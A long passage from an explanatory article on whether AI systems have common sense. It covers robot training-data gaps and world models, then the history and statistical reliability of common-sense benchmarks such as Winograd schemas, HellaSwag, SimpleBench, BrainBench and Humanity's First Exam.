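Video can therefore teach a robot a good deal about dexterity, contrary to the strongest version of Brooks's claim. It is not yet clear whether it can teach enough. Zheng and Niu's team tested each trained controller only 10 to 16 times per task, on tasks it had practised. Cameras also miss some details of contact, because the hand often hides the point where it touches an object, and a hard object such as a key barely deforms.

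Robots may be able to use touch as well as cameras. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that many touch sensors use optics to measure how a soft pad deforms. Brooks himself describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a person moves a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own, while sensors in its fingers record what it touches. If such devices become cheap, researchers could start to collect the missing touch data.

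### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg tried to measure the shortage of recordings of every kind. According to The Robot Report, he disagrees with executives such as Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, who believe humanoid robots will be performing surgery or working as butlers within a few years. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, reasoned as follows:

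1. Take all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts pictures.
2. Convert them into the time a person would need to read or view them. This comes to about 100,000 years.
3. Compare the largest set of robot data, meaning video together with the robot's motor commands. It held about one year of recordings, and many people and robots working in parallel had collected it in less than a year.
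4. At roughly one year of recordings per calendar year, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

Goldberg cites a post by Kevin Black of the company Physical Intelligence for the conversion in the second step. A calculation with round numbers gives a similar result. Fifteen trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, are about 11 trillion words. Someone reading 200 words a minute, day and night, would need about 107,000 years to read them.

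The last step depends most on collection staying at the same rate. If the stock of recordings instead doubled every year, starting from one year's worth, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. The stock has already grown. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes training on 20,000 hours (2.3 years) of real robot data, and in late 2025 Generalist AI announced 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of manipulation data. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually, but he doubts that the public and investors will wait very long for them.

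The comparison also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of movement as a language model needs hours of reading, and nobody has shown this. The computer scientist Yann LeCun points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which is less than two years of continuous recording. Children learn to handle cups in that time, but they have touch, choose their own actions, and may have the efficient learning that Erdil attributes to evolution. The figure of 100,000 years therefore applies to a learner that needs as much data as today's language models do.

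Finally, the calculation counts only recordings of robots. Engineers usually build vision-language-action models, networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements, on top of models already trained on text and pictures from the web. A robot using such a model doesn't need its own recordings to learn what a mug looks like, though it still has to learn how to grip one.

Simulation can supply more of the missing experience. Goldberg agrees that it works for robots that fly or walk, but calls it unreliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. *Physical AI* also distinguishes walking from handling, but reports more success with handling than Goldberg does. In a project called InternData-A1, researchers trained a model on 630,000 simulated trajectories alone, and it matched a well-known model of the same design that had learned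 largely from real robots. Simulated training works best when success depends mainly on shape and position, as in picking up and placing objects. In a study of robots pushing objects across a flat surface, adding simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the researchers also added real data.

Video of people is the most plentiful source of data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but Goldberg thinks it is too hard to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images. Zheng and Niu's software produced noisy estimates of hand position, yet the video still helped, which suggests that precision matters less than Goldberg feared. But most of the video they used came from cameras that people wore, which show the hands much better than a typical YouTube clip.

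Goldberg's solution is to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable at narrow jobs, put them to work, and save the data they record. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose robots recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels, or about one every seven seconds of robot time. These data are limited because they all come from handling parcels.

Working robots record their own mistakes, which demonstrations leave out. A robot that copies an expert will sometimes make a small error and end up in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to make another. *Physical AI* cites a proof that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling a task's length may quadruple the loss. If an expert also shows what to do in the situations the robot gets itself into, the loss grows roughly in proportion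 to the number of steps, provided the expert can recover from a single error with little loss. Adding more flawless demonstrations does not have this effect.

### Whether more data keeps helping

Several groups have measured how performance changes as the training data grow. Zheng and Niu's team, *UniWAM* (2026) and *Motus2* (2026) each found that prediction error falls by a fixed amount every time the hours of data double. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) instead reports how often robots completed tasks they had no specific training for.

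| Study | Data | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Error in predicting human hand movements | Log-linear fall, R² = 0.9983 |
| *Motus2* | 2,000 to 20,000 hours of stereo human video | Error in predicting human movements | Approximately log-linear fall |
| *UniWAM* | 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without as much human video | Validation loss (error on data held back from training) | Log-linear fall |
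| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | 3,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data | Success and partial progress on 25 tasks | Steady rise |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 hours of training data | Success on one of two robots | Rise from 17.1% to 44.1% |

In the first and third studies in the table, the robots also did better at real tasks as the error in predicting hand movements fell. This gives a measured relationship between data and skill, which the forecasters Dreyfus criticised did not have.

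The *GE-Act 2.0* figures show how hard it is to extrapolate such a relationship. Success rose from 27.3% at 5,000 hours to 44.1% at 30,000, or about 6.5 percentage points per doubling of data. Over the whole range, the gain averaged about 4.1 points per doubling. If each further doubling kept adding the same amount, reaching 95% would take some 800 years of recordings at the faster rate and 20,000 at the slower one. The researchers did not hold computing power constant, so more data may not account for all of the rise. On one task, working a zip, the robots failed all 240 trials, whatever the amount of data.

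Zips require precision, which most of this research has not studied. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that robotics researchers have mainly asked whether more varied data help robots cope with new rooms and objects. *Teach and Grow* (2026) adds that the published laws describe training before a robot goes to work, or extra computation during a single task, but not a robot that keeps learning new skills on the job, as a person does.

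### LeCun's case for a model of the world

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, thinks the main problem is that language models learn to predict the next word, and people rarely write down what everyone can see, such as that a cup moves with the tray it stands on. In his view, a machine that has learned only from text cannot reliably work out the physical consequences of an action before taking it. He also doesn't think it should learn to predict video pixel by pixel, because much of what a camera sees, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and doesn't matter.

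His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sets out his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns camera input into a list of numbers that summarises the scene. A second network, the predictor, takes this summary and a possible action and predicts the summary of the next scene. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the encoder's summary of the actual next scene. Because the system predicts only the summary, the encoder can omit the leaves. To choose what to do, the machine tries many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to its goal.

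Researchers at Meta have built such systems. According to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of the field, Assran and colleagues enlarged the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos. After further training on under 62 hours of robot video, their model, V-JEPA 2, could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not seen.

*RoboJEPA* (2026) tests whether models of this kind improve predictably with size. It fits four kinds of curve to the prediction errors of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), then checks each curve against models with 4 and 8 billion. The ordinary power law, L(C) = E + AC^α, relates the error L to the training computation C through a constant exponent α. A second-order version came two to three times closer to the larger models' actual errors. LeCun's approach therefore has its own trend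 to extrapolate, at least as far as 8 billion parameters, though the trend is in prediction error rather than completed tasks.

The main reply to LeCun is that the methods he rejects also work to some extent. Text contained enough information about the sizes of boxes and pens to settle Bar-Hillel's sentence, though language models have a mixed record on tests of intuitive physics. Models that generate whole video frames have also been useful to robots. *WoW* (2025) reports that the quality of its generated video improved along a power law as the training set grew from 30,000 to 2 million samples, although doubling the model from 7 to 14 billion parameters added only about 6%. *Physical AI* describes a project called DreamGen, in which a humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours from generated video after people had demonstrated a single pick-and-place task in one room.

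Demonstrations contain few failures, so video models trained on them tend to predict that whatever the robot tries will succeed, a fault that bears on LeCun's complaint. One remedy is to let the robot act, correct the model using the results, and then train the robot on the corrected model. A system called VLAW used this method to raise a real robot's success rate by 39.2 percentage points over the original controller. The method also did better than training on the robot's successful attempts alone.

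## Written questions, from pronoun puzzles to trick questions

A machine can answer written questions without a sense of touch or recordings of robots at work, so the obstacles to physical skill do not apply. Several times since 2012, researchers have published a type of question that they expected only a machine with common sense to answer. Each time, language models later learned to answer most of the questions, and researchers wrote harder ones.

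### Pronouns that grammar cannot settle

In 2012, the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an improvement on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Levesque objected that the Turing test requires a machine to invent a false identity and lets it fill the time with jokes and clever asides. He wanted a test made up of short questions with definite answers, scored without human judges.

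A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. Terry Winograd published the original example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People see at once that "they" means the councilmen. But if "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. Grammar allows either reading of both sentences. Readers choose correctly because they know that officials may refuse a permit to prevent trouble, and that a group calling for violence gives officials a reason to refuse.

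Levesque had good reason to think that word statistics would not be enough. The two sentences share every word but one, so any clue in the shared words favors the same group both times. A program that followed such clues would get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50% without solving any pair. The word that changes could still reveal the answer, as in a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant (or carcinogenic). Only the women could be pregnant, so a program would need just a list of which words go together, and Levesque rejected such sentences as too easy. In a proper schema, either group could fear or advocate violence, and he argued that a reader has to know how councilmen and demonstrators typically behave.

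### How language models solved them

In 2014, the software company Nuance Communications announced a $25,000 prize for a program that could answer the questions about as well as people, who get 92–96% right. To win, a program had to reach 90%. Four teams entered the first contest, in July 2016. The best team scored 58% in the opening round, which used pronoun questions adapted from literature, and no team reached the second round. The organisers cancelled the 2018 contest because too few teams wanted to enter.

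In June 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried a method with no explicit reasoning in it. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used a language model to calculate how probable this made the rest of the sentence. For the first of Winograd's sentences, the program compares two values:

- P("feared violence" | "… because the city councilmen")
- P("feared violence" | "… because the demonstrators")

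Suppose the value for "feared violence" is 0.004 with the councilmen as the subject and 0.001 with the demonstrators, and the values for "advocated violence" are 0.0002 and 0.0006. The program then picks the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, though no step in the calculation represents a reason for refusing a permit.

Trinh and Le's models got 63.7% of a standard set of 273 sentences right (174 sentences). In 2019, another team further trained a larger model of the same family as Google's BERT on thousands of similar problems and reached 90.1% (246 sentences). A year later, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% without such training. In 2023, Davis, Morgenstern and three colleagues, including the sceptic Gary Marcus, published *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

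Morgenstern told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that she and her colleagues had been wrong to believe the challenge would require commonsense reasoning. The pronouns could be resolved using statistics from very large collections of sentences. Levesque had ruled out questions that simple associations between two words could answer. But a network trained on billions of words can also learn how "refused", "permit" and "feared" relate to one another, which is much closer to knowing how councils behave.

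So either the schemas never required common sense or the models had acquired some of it. Morgenstern leaned towards the first explanation. She accepted that the statistics reflect part of people's commonsense knowledge, but thought real common sense would also connect ideas that are far apart in a text or that nobody has written down.

### Questions chosen because models missed them

Researchers next used language models to help create questions that were hard for language models. WinoGrande, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues published in 2019, has about 44,000 problems in Winograd's style. People recruited online wrote the sentences. An algorithm then removed problems that a simple classifier could answer from a language model's numerical summary of the text, since these probably contained accidental clues. People scored 94.0% on the remaining problems, and the best model scored 79.1%.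 By March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 87.5%.

HellaSwag, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues also published in 2019, tests whether a machine can tell what happens next. Each item describes a scene and offers four endings. In one, a woman with a bucket is trying to bath a dog that keeps running around. The right ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs off again, and one of the wrong ones is that she climbs into the bath with it. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and a second model tried to spot them. The researchers replaced the endings it spotted until the set fooled the second model but not people. People chose correctly more than 95% of the time, while the best model at the time scored less than 48%. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-3 scored 79.3% in 2020, and GPT-4 matched people in 2023 with 95.3%.

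HellaSwag replaced SWAG, an easier version that the same group had published in August 2018. BERT came close to the human score on SWAG about two months later. Similarly, about a year into DARPA's four-year Machine Common Sense programme, some participants had already met most of its goals for existing tests, according to its manager, Matt Turek. He attributed this to the rapid improvement of language models, but did not think the models had learned common sense.

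The filtering partly explains the low early scores. An item survived only if a 2019 model tended to get it wrong, so the first results are weak evidence of how often those models would have failed on randomly chosen scenes. But the filtering can't explain the later high scores, because people still agreed on the answers and GPT-4 chose the same endings they did.

### SimpleBench

The right answer in HellaSwag is usually the most typical continuation of the scene. Newer tests, of which SimpleBench is the best known, use questions whose typical answer is wrong. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with some that depend on a trick of wording. One published example describes someone dropping ice cubes into a frying pan minute by minute, with figures that seem to call for working out an average. The question is how many whole cubes are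 in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is none, because an egg is frying in the pan and the heat melts the ice.

Each question has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a page from a research group that tracks progress in AI, each model answers all 213 questions five times. The published score is the average of the five runs, so it estimates pass@1, the chance of a correct answer on a single try. The standard prompt tells the model that it is an expert at reasoning and always picks "the most realistic answer", which hints that realism matters more than arithmetic. A prompt tailored more closely to the questions raised scores only slightly.

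Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained, wrote in *Simple Bench* in September 2024 that English speakers could score over 90% on the test, while the leading models got less than 50%. He kept the questions private so they wouldn't end up in training data, though he has since published a sample. The models' best score then rose as follows.

| Model | Date of version | Score |
|---|---|---|
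| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Google) | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | By June 2026 | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 86.6% (unconfirmed) |

The first three scores come from SimpleBench's leaderboard in November 2025, and the next two from a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko that tracks changes at the top of such tables. The last score is less certain because Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page from a web browser company, reports it from a copy of the leaderboard dated 8 September and marks it as unverified. The same copy had GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, GPT-6 Astra at 83.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 82.4%. If these figures are right, models from three companies were within about four points of one another.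 The official scores now appear first on LMCouncil, a site that Philip announced in his newsletter, Signal to Noise.

Among the weakest models on the 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in the summer of 2024, scored 17.8%, about the same as blind guessing. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, or roughly 23 of 213 questions, when guessing would have gotten 35 or 36 right. It did worse than chance because it had learned enough in training to favor the wrong answers.

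By 21 November 2026, the SimpleBench site had crossed out the claim that people outperformed every model tested, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in its subtitle, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". The introduction still described a test on which people with a high-school education do better than the best models.

### What nine people can establish

The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%, the average of nine people. A 2.9-point lead over that average may mean nothing, depending on how many questions each person answered. According to Tabbit, each answered 25 questions drawn at random, and all were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics.

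The figure of 25 can't be exactly right. If nine people answered 25 questions each, 188 correct answers out of 225 would be 83.6% and 189 would be 84.0%, so a score of 83.7% is impossible. Perhaps some people answered a few more or fewer. Tabbit writes that the nine covered all the questions, whereas Epoch AI mentions only "some of the questions". If each person's 25 were an independent random draw, about a third of the 213 questions would have gone unasked.

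Still, 25 is enough for an estimate. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent answers is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.837 and n = 225, this is about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 79% to 89%. Fable 5.1's reported score falls well inside it.

That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 225 answers as if each came from a different person. Some people are better at trick questions than others, and a group of nine may happen to include several who are good at them. If the individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average would be 10/√9, or 3.3 points, and the interval would widen to about 76–91% after the usual correction for so small a group.

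The model's score is also uncertain, because another 213 questions of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different result. If we account for both sources of error but still treat the 225 human answers as independent, the data are consistent with Fable 5.1 being anywhere from nearly 4 points worse than people to more than 9 points better. Narrowing the interval around the human score to 3 points either way would take about 600 answers, or 25 each from 24 people, and more if people differ much in skill.

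The same doubt applies to the months when people were officially ahead. Claude Fable's 81.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.6% were both inside the human interval, so the claim that people beat every model had lost its support before anyone withdrew it. The human lead over Gemini 3 Pro, at 76.4%, was borderline. The last human lead these scores clearly support was over Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 62.4%. The best models therefore caught up with the average participant on SimpleBench at some point between late 2025 and the autumn of 2026, but the baseline is too rough to show when, or whether they have since moved ahead.

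They may not match a careful person, though. Philip's figure of over 90% referred to what people can score, and some of the nine could have scored that high even with an average of 83.7%.

### The car wash

In February 2026, a single question attracted more attention than most full tests. The company Opper asked 53 models whether someone who wanted to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. According to the Romanian technology site TechRider.ro, 42 of the models recommended walking. Most of these gave much the same reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. The 11 that recommended driving included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

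Two of the 11 correct answers, from Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, relied on strange reasoning. They claimed that walking 50 metres might pollute more than driving, because walking burns calories, people replace these by eating, and producing food causes pollution. Neither answer mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash, so at most nine models answered correctly for the right reason.

Each model answered only once, so these results are a poor guide to any particular system. GPT-5 passed and its successor GPT-5.1 failed, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, passed. But luck can't explain the total. If the models had chosen at random between the two answers, about 26 of them would have said to drive.

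### BrainBench

One question can't show how wide the weakness is. In March 2026, *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) extended the idea to 100 questions, five for each of 20 types of mistake. Some closely resemble the car wash question. A boat needs repairs and the dock is 100 metres along the shore, so should its owner walk or sail? Someone's internet connection has failed, so should they search online for a solution or phone the provider? Other types involve stereotypes, nested negatives, sarcasm, and accounts of something nobody could have seen from where they stood. Some questions are a single line, and others hide the mistake in a longer story with confident but bad advice.

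Tang gave the questions to eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI without any special instructions, and another language model marked the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.3% when it reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, or 74.0% with extended reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored 39.7%. With only 100 questions, each score could be off by eight or nine points in either direction, so the ranking of the top six is unreliable. But the 31-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is far too large to be chance.

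Tang meant the questions to be trivially easy for any adult but did not test them on people, so the best model's 80.3% does not measure a gap to human performance. Every model failed three of the questions on every attempt, which could reflect a shared blind spot or errors in the answer key. Tang also based the question types on known model mistakes, so a model that fails a fifth of these questions would fail far fewer ordinary ones.

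The consistency scores are lower than the averages. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning got 74% of the questions right every time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 58%, although its average was 74.3%. Tang describes these as results from ten runs, but the totals add up to 300 answers per model, or three per question. Ten runs would probably have lowered the consistency scores further, since a model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting it right in all three runs but a 35% chance in all ten. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary prompts that is also meant to test reliability.

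BrainBench offers a rough check on whether progress carries over to new questions. SimpleBench dates from 2024 and BrainBench from 2026, and different people wrote them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are near the bottom of both, and later models do much better on both. We would expect this if the gains were general, but the check is weaker than it looks because Tang drew on SimpleBench when choosing the types of mistake to test.

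### Why the usual answer wins

The two hardest types of question on BrainBench, with an average of 40%, were those about something that could not be seen from the place described and those like the car wash question, in which an object has to come along. Tang attributes the failures to models following a rule that is right in most similar-sounding cases. People who ask whether to walk or drive 50 metres are nearly always asking about the effort, and the sensible answer is to walk. At a car wash, however, the car must be there too, which nobody bothers to state. Tang thinks the models have this knowledge but fail to apply it. That is plausible, since a model that can describe how a car wash works must have some information about where the car goes, but BrainBench has no separate questions to test whether the models have the knowledge.

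A sensible rule can produce a terrible score. Suppose that out of 100 questions about going somewhere nearby, 95 are only about the effort and 5 involve something that has to be brought along. A model that considers only the distance will get 95 right, but it will score zero on a test made up of the other five. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both scored 0% on questions like those five, where random guessing would have scored about 50%. This is good evidence that they were using the rule, though it doesn't show how often they give silly advice.

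Bar-Hillel raised this problem with McCarthy in 1958, asking how a machine can pick out the few relevant facts. Language models still have trouble with it when a case resembles many others but differs in the one respect that matters.

Extended reasoning helped only a little on BrainBench, adding about three points for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, although it should help if models fail because they settle on the usual answer too soon. Tang also found question types on which it lowered scores, and called this the "overthinking paradox", but the evidence is thin because each type has only five questions, each run three times. GPT-5.4's fall of 26.7 points on everyday physics amounts to four answers out of fifteen. On questions like the car wash one, GPT-5.4 got two more answers right with extended reasoning, and Opus 4.6 got one fewer.

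Scores improved much more with newer models than with longer reasoning. On the type of question where GPT-4o got nothing right, Opus 4.6 answered 11 out of 15 correctly without extended reasoning. All these results predate Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra. The car-wash question is now of little use for testing such models because it has been widely posted online with its answer, but a tester can easily replace the car with a boat, a bicycle or a dog that needs a vet.

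## Whether high scores show common sense

GPT-4 matched the human score on HellaSwag in 2023, but that is evidence of common sense only if HellaSwag measures common sense. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. It also has predictive validity to the degree that its scores predict performance on other tasks that matter. A driving theory exam, for example, may measure knowledge of the traffic rules very well but be poor at predicting who will crash.

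### Faulty questions

In 2023, Ernest Davis, who helped devise the Winograd Schema Challenge, surveyed more than 100 written tests of common sense. According to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), he found widespread problems with their quality. That paper focuses on one test, HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in the part of the test that researchers normally use, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of two people. The model generally agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other.

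Gemini found grammar or spelling mistakes in 31% of the scene descriptions, 24% of the right endings and 69% of the sets of wrong endings. In 85% of the questions, some of the wrong endings were wildly implausible, such as one about improving the colour of a car seat by using "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". The right endings came from existing texts and a 2018 language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model taking the test can often find the answer by picking the best-written ending.

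To test how much this matters, the researchers deleted the scene description or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, compared with the roughly 25% expected if the models had depended entirely on the scene and had to guess without it. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, answered about 92% of the questions correctly with the scene and 70% without it. In one comparison, all ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly without the scene, which would almost never happen if they were guessing.

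A model can therefore score 70% on HellaSwag without understanding what is happening in the scene. Much of the rise from under 48% in 2019 could have come from models getting better at recognising odd sentences. But this can't explain the last 20 points or so, since Qwen needed the scene to get those questions right.

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using some knowledge of the world. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give an example in *BenchMarker* of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling, which takes such knowledge. To separate the two cases, their software asks models to guess the missing question and counts a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question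 is wrong.

Balepur and colleagues also used language models to check 12 multiple-choice tests against 19 rules that teachers follow when they write exams. The models reported that every HellaSwag question broke at least two of the rules, but many of these faults could be false alarms. The best model they tried agreed with human experts on only about 82% of such decisions, while a judge that never reported a fault would have agreed on 74%. With 19 rules, a false-alarm rate of 10% would by itself produce about two reported faults per question.

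Faults in the questions can lower scores as well as raise them. Balepur's team found that models did worse on questions with several writing errors. According to Gemini's check, 8% of HellaSwag questions have more than one acceptable answer and 1% have the wrong answer marked as correct. Even a model with perfect common sense would lose points on these, so a difference of two or three points near the top of the scale is little evidence that one model has more common sense than another.

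### Whether the scores predict anything else

A test with faulty questions could still be useful if the models that do well on it also do well elsewhere. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked this with 23 freely downloadable models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models belong to six families, a family being a series of related models such as Llama 3. Each model took 19 tests:

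- Four popular tests of common sense: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions.
- A reworked version of each of the four, from which other researchers had removed bad questions or in which they had reworded the questions. GoldenSwag, for example, keeps only about 1,500 of HellaSwag's 10,000 questions.
- Three controls that call for other knowledge: one on grammar, one on graduate-level science, and one on mathematics and logic.
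- Eight "downstream" tasks, which require everyday knowledge about beliefs, intentions, time or physical events but present it in a richer context.

The controls are needed because more capable models tend to do better on nearly every task. If models that score well on HellaSwag are also good at following a story, general ability may explain both, and a grammar test might also have predicted how well they follow a story.

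Gevers and Daelemans first compared rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Then they tested whether adding commonsense scores to model size and the controls improved predictions of downstream scores for unfamiliar models. They fitted a formula to five of the six model families, used it to predict the scores of the sixth, and repeated this until they had left out each family once.

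| Downstream task | Questions | What the model has to work out | Prediction with commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | About 192 | What someone with mistaken information believes | Much better |
| TRIP | About 100 | Whether a series of physical events makes sense | Much better |
| Presupposition | About 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | Somewhat useful |
| Implicature | About 121 | What a speaker implies without saying it | Useful on one of two measures |
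| Indirect Requests | About 64 | Whether a remark is really a request | Useful on one of two measures |
| TimeDial | 60 | Which time or duration fits a conversation | Useful for accuracy |
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels | Worse than guessing the average |
| SARC7 | About 100 | How a remark is sarcastic | Worse than guessing the average |

On False Beliefs, the best formula accounted for 48% of the variation in accuracy between models. Without the commonsense scores, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. So the scores do help predict how new models will perform, but mainly on two of the eight tasks. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two are the most similar to the original tests, since both involve choosing the option that fits a situation.

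Rankings on commonsense tests were a poor guide to which model to use for a downstream task. Models moved by an average of six places between a commonsense test and a downstream task. If the two rankings had been unrelated, 23 models would have moved by an average of 7.7 places. On Implicature, by one measure, models with higher commonsense scores tended to do worse.

Cleaning up the questions didn't make the tests better predictors. Three of the four reworked tests ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals. The exception was WinoWhat, which rewords the sentences in WinoGrande. Its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. The tests of physical common sense also weren't reliably the best predictors of physical tasks, and the social test wasn't reliably the best predictor of social tasks.

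After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted the correlations for model size, family and control scores, none remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models, and with each CEI question worth more than three percentage points, the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship. The adjustment also assumes that common sense is separate from general ability. If models acquire common sense as they become more capable overall, adjusting for general ability removes some of what the test was meant to measure.

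The study included none of the leading models of 2026, and it scored models by the probability they gave each answer, without letting them reason first. It is strong evidence against choosing a small model by its HellaSwag score, but weaker evidence about whether the large gains between generations of leading models carry over to other tasks.

### Getting easy questions right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that can answer an easy question do so reliably. Their test, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three close variants. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

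Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the consistency score, called family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family of four prompt variants only if it answers each variant correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. Among the 18 models tested, the top five got 96–98% of single tries right, but their consistency scores averaged 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

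The drop from 97% to 85.8% is much smaller than it would be if mistakes happened at random. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). If a model always repeated the same answer to a given prompt, and its bad prompts were scattered independently among the families, it would get all 16 right 89% of the time (0.97 to the fourth power). The real figure is close to 89%, so most of the mistakes must be concentrated on particular prompts.

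GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single tries right. If its mistakes had been spread randomly, its consistency score would have been about 70%. Its actual score implies that nearly all its mistakes fell in about a tenth of the families. Someone who mostly asks it to count objects in photographs might therefore see it make mistakes constantly, while someone who asks about other things might never see one.

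The score doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that models had failed. They started from simple mistakes that people had shared on social media and sorted the abilities involved into 23 types. They then wrote new prompts for each type and kept one only if at least one of five models from the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expert knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd, a requirement the researchers called "Shock Value".

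Some prompts may have qualified by chance. Five models with four tries each give 20 answers per prompt. Even if every answer had a 97% chance of being right, there would be a 46% chance of at least one mistake. The test probably includes some prompts that were never especially hard for models and others that they regularly get wrong.

People also make mistakes on this test. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters solved each original prompt in the final set, and they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models beat that average by several points. But a person who miscounts the mugs in one picture may well get the next three right, so this single-attempt figure can't be compared with the models' consistency scores.

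The test measures vision more than common sense. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports 316 prompts with images and 228 with text alone. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, with 31% involving positions, directions or paths in a picture and 23% involving counting objects. Only four of the 136 families are about common sense and physical reasoning. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual prompts than with text and symbols, which makes sense if the model misreads the picture before it starts to reason.

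### How far people agree

People disagree about many statements that test writers treat as common sense. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) analysed the answers of 2,046 people to 4,407 statements. Each person judged 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Of those who judged the statement that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 89% agreed, and all of them expected most others to agree. But only 12 out of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up."

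The researchers then scored people and models the same way, without an answer key. A respondent's consensus score is the share of statements on which they agree with the majority. Their awareness score is the share on which they correctly predict what the majority thinks. The overall score is the square root of the product of the two, so someone with 80% for consensus and 90% for awareness would get about 85%.

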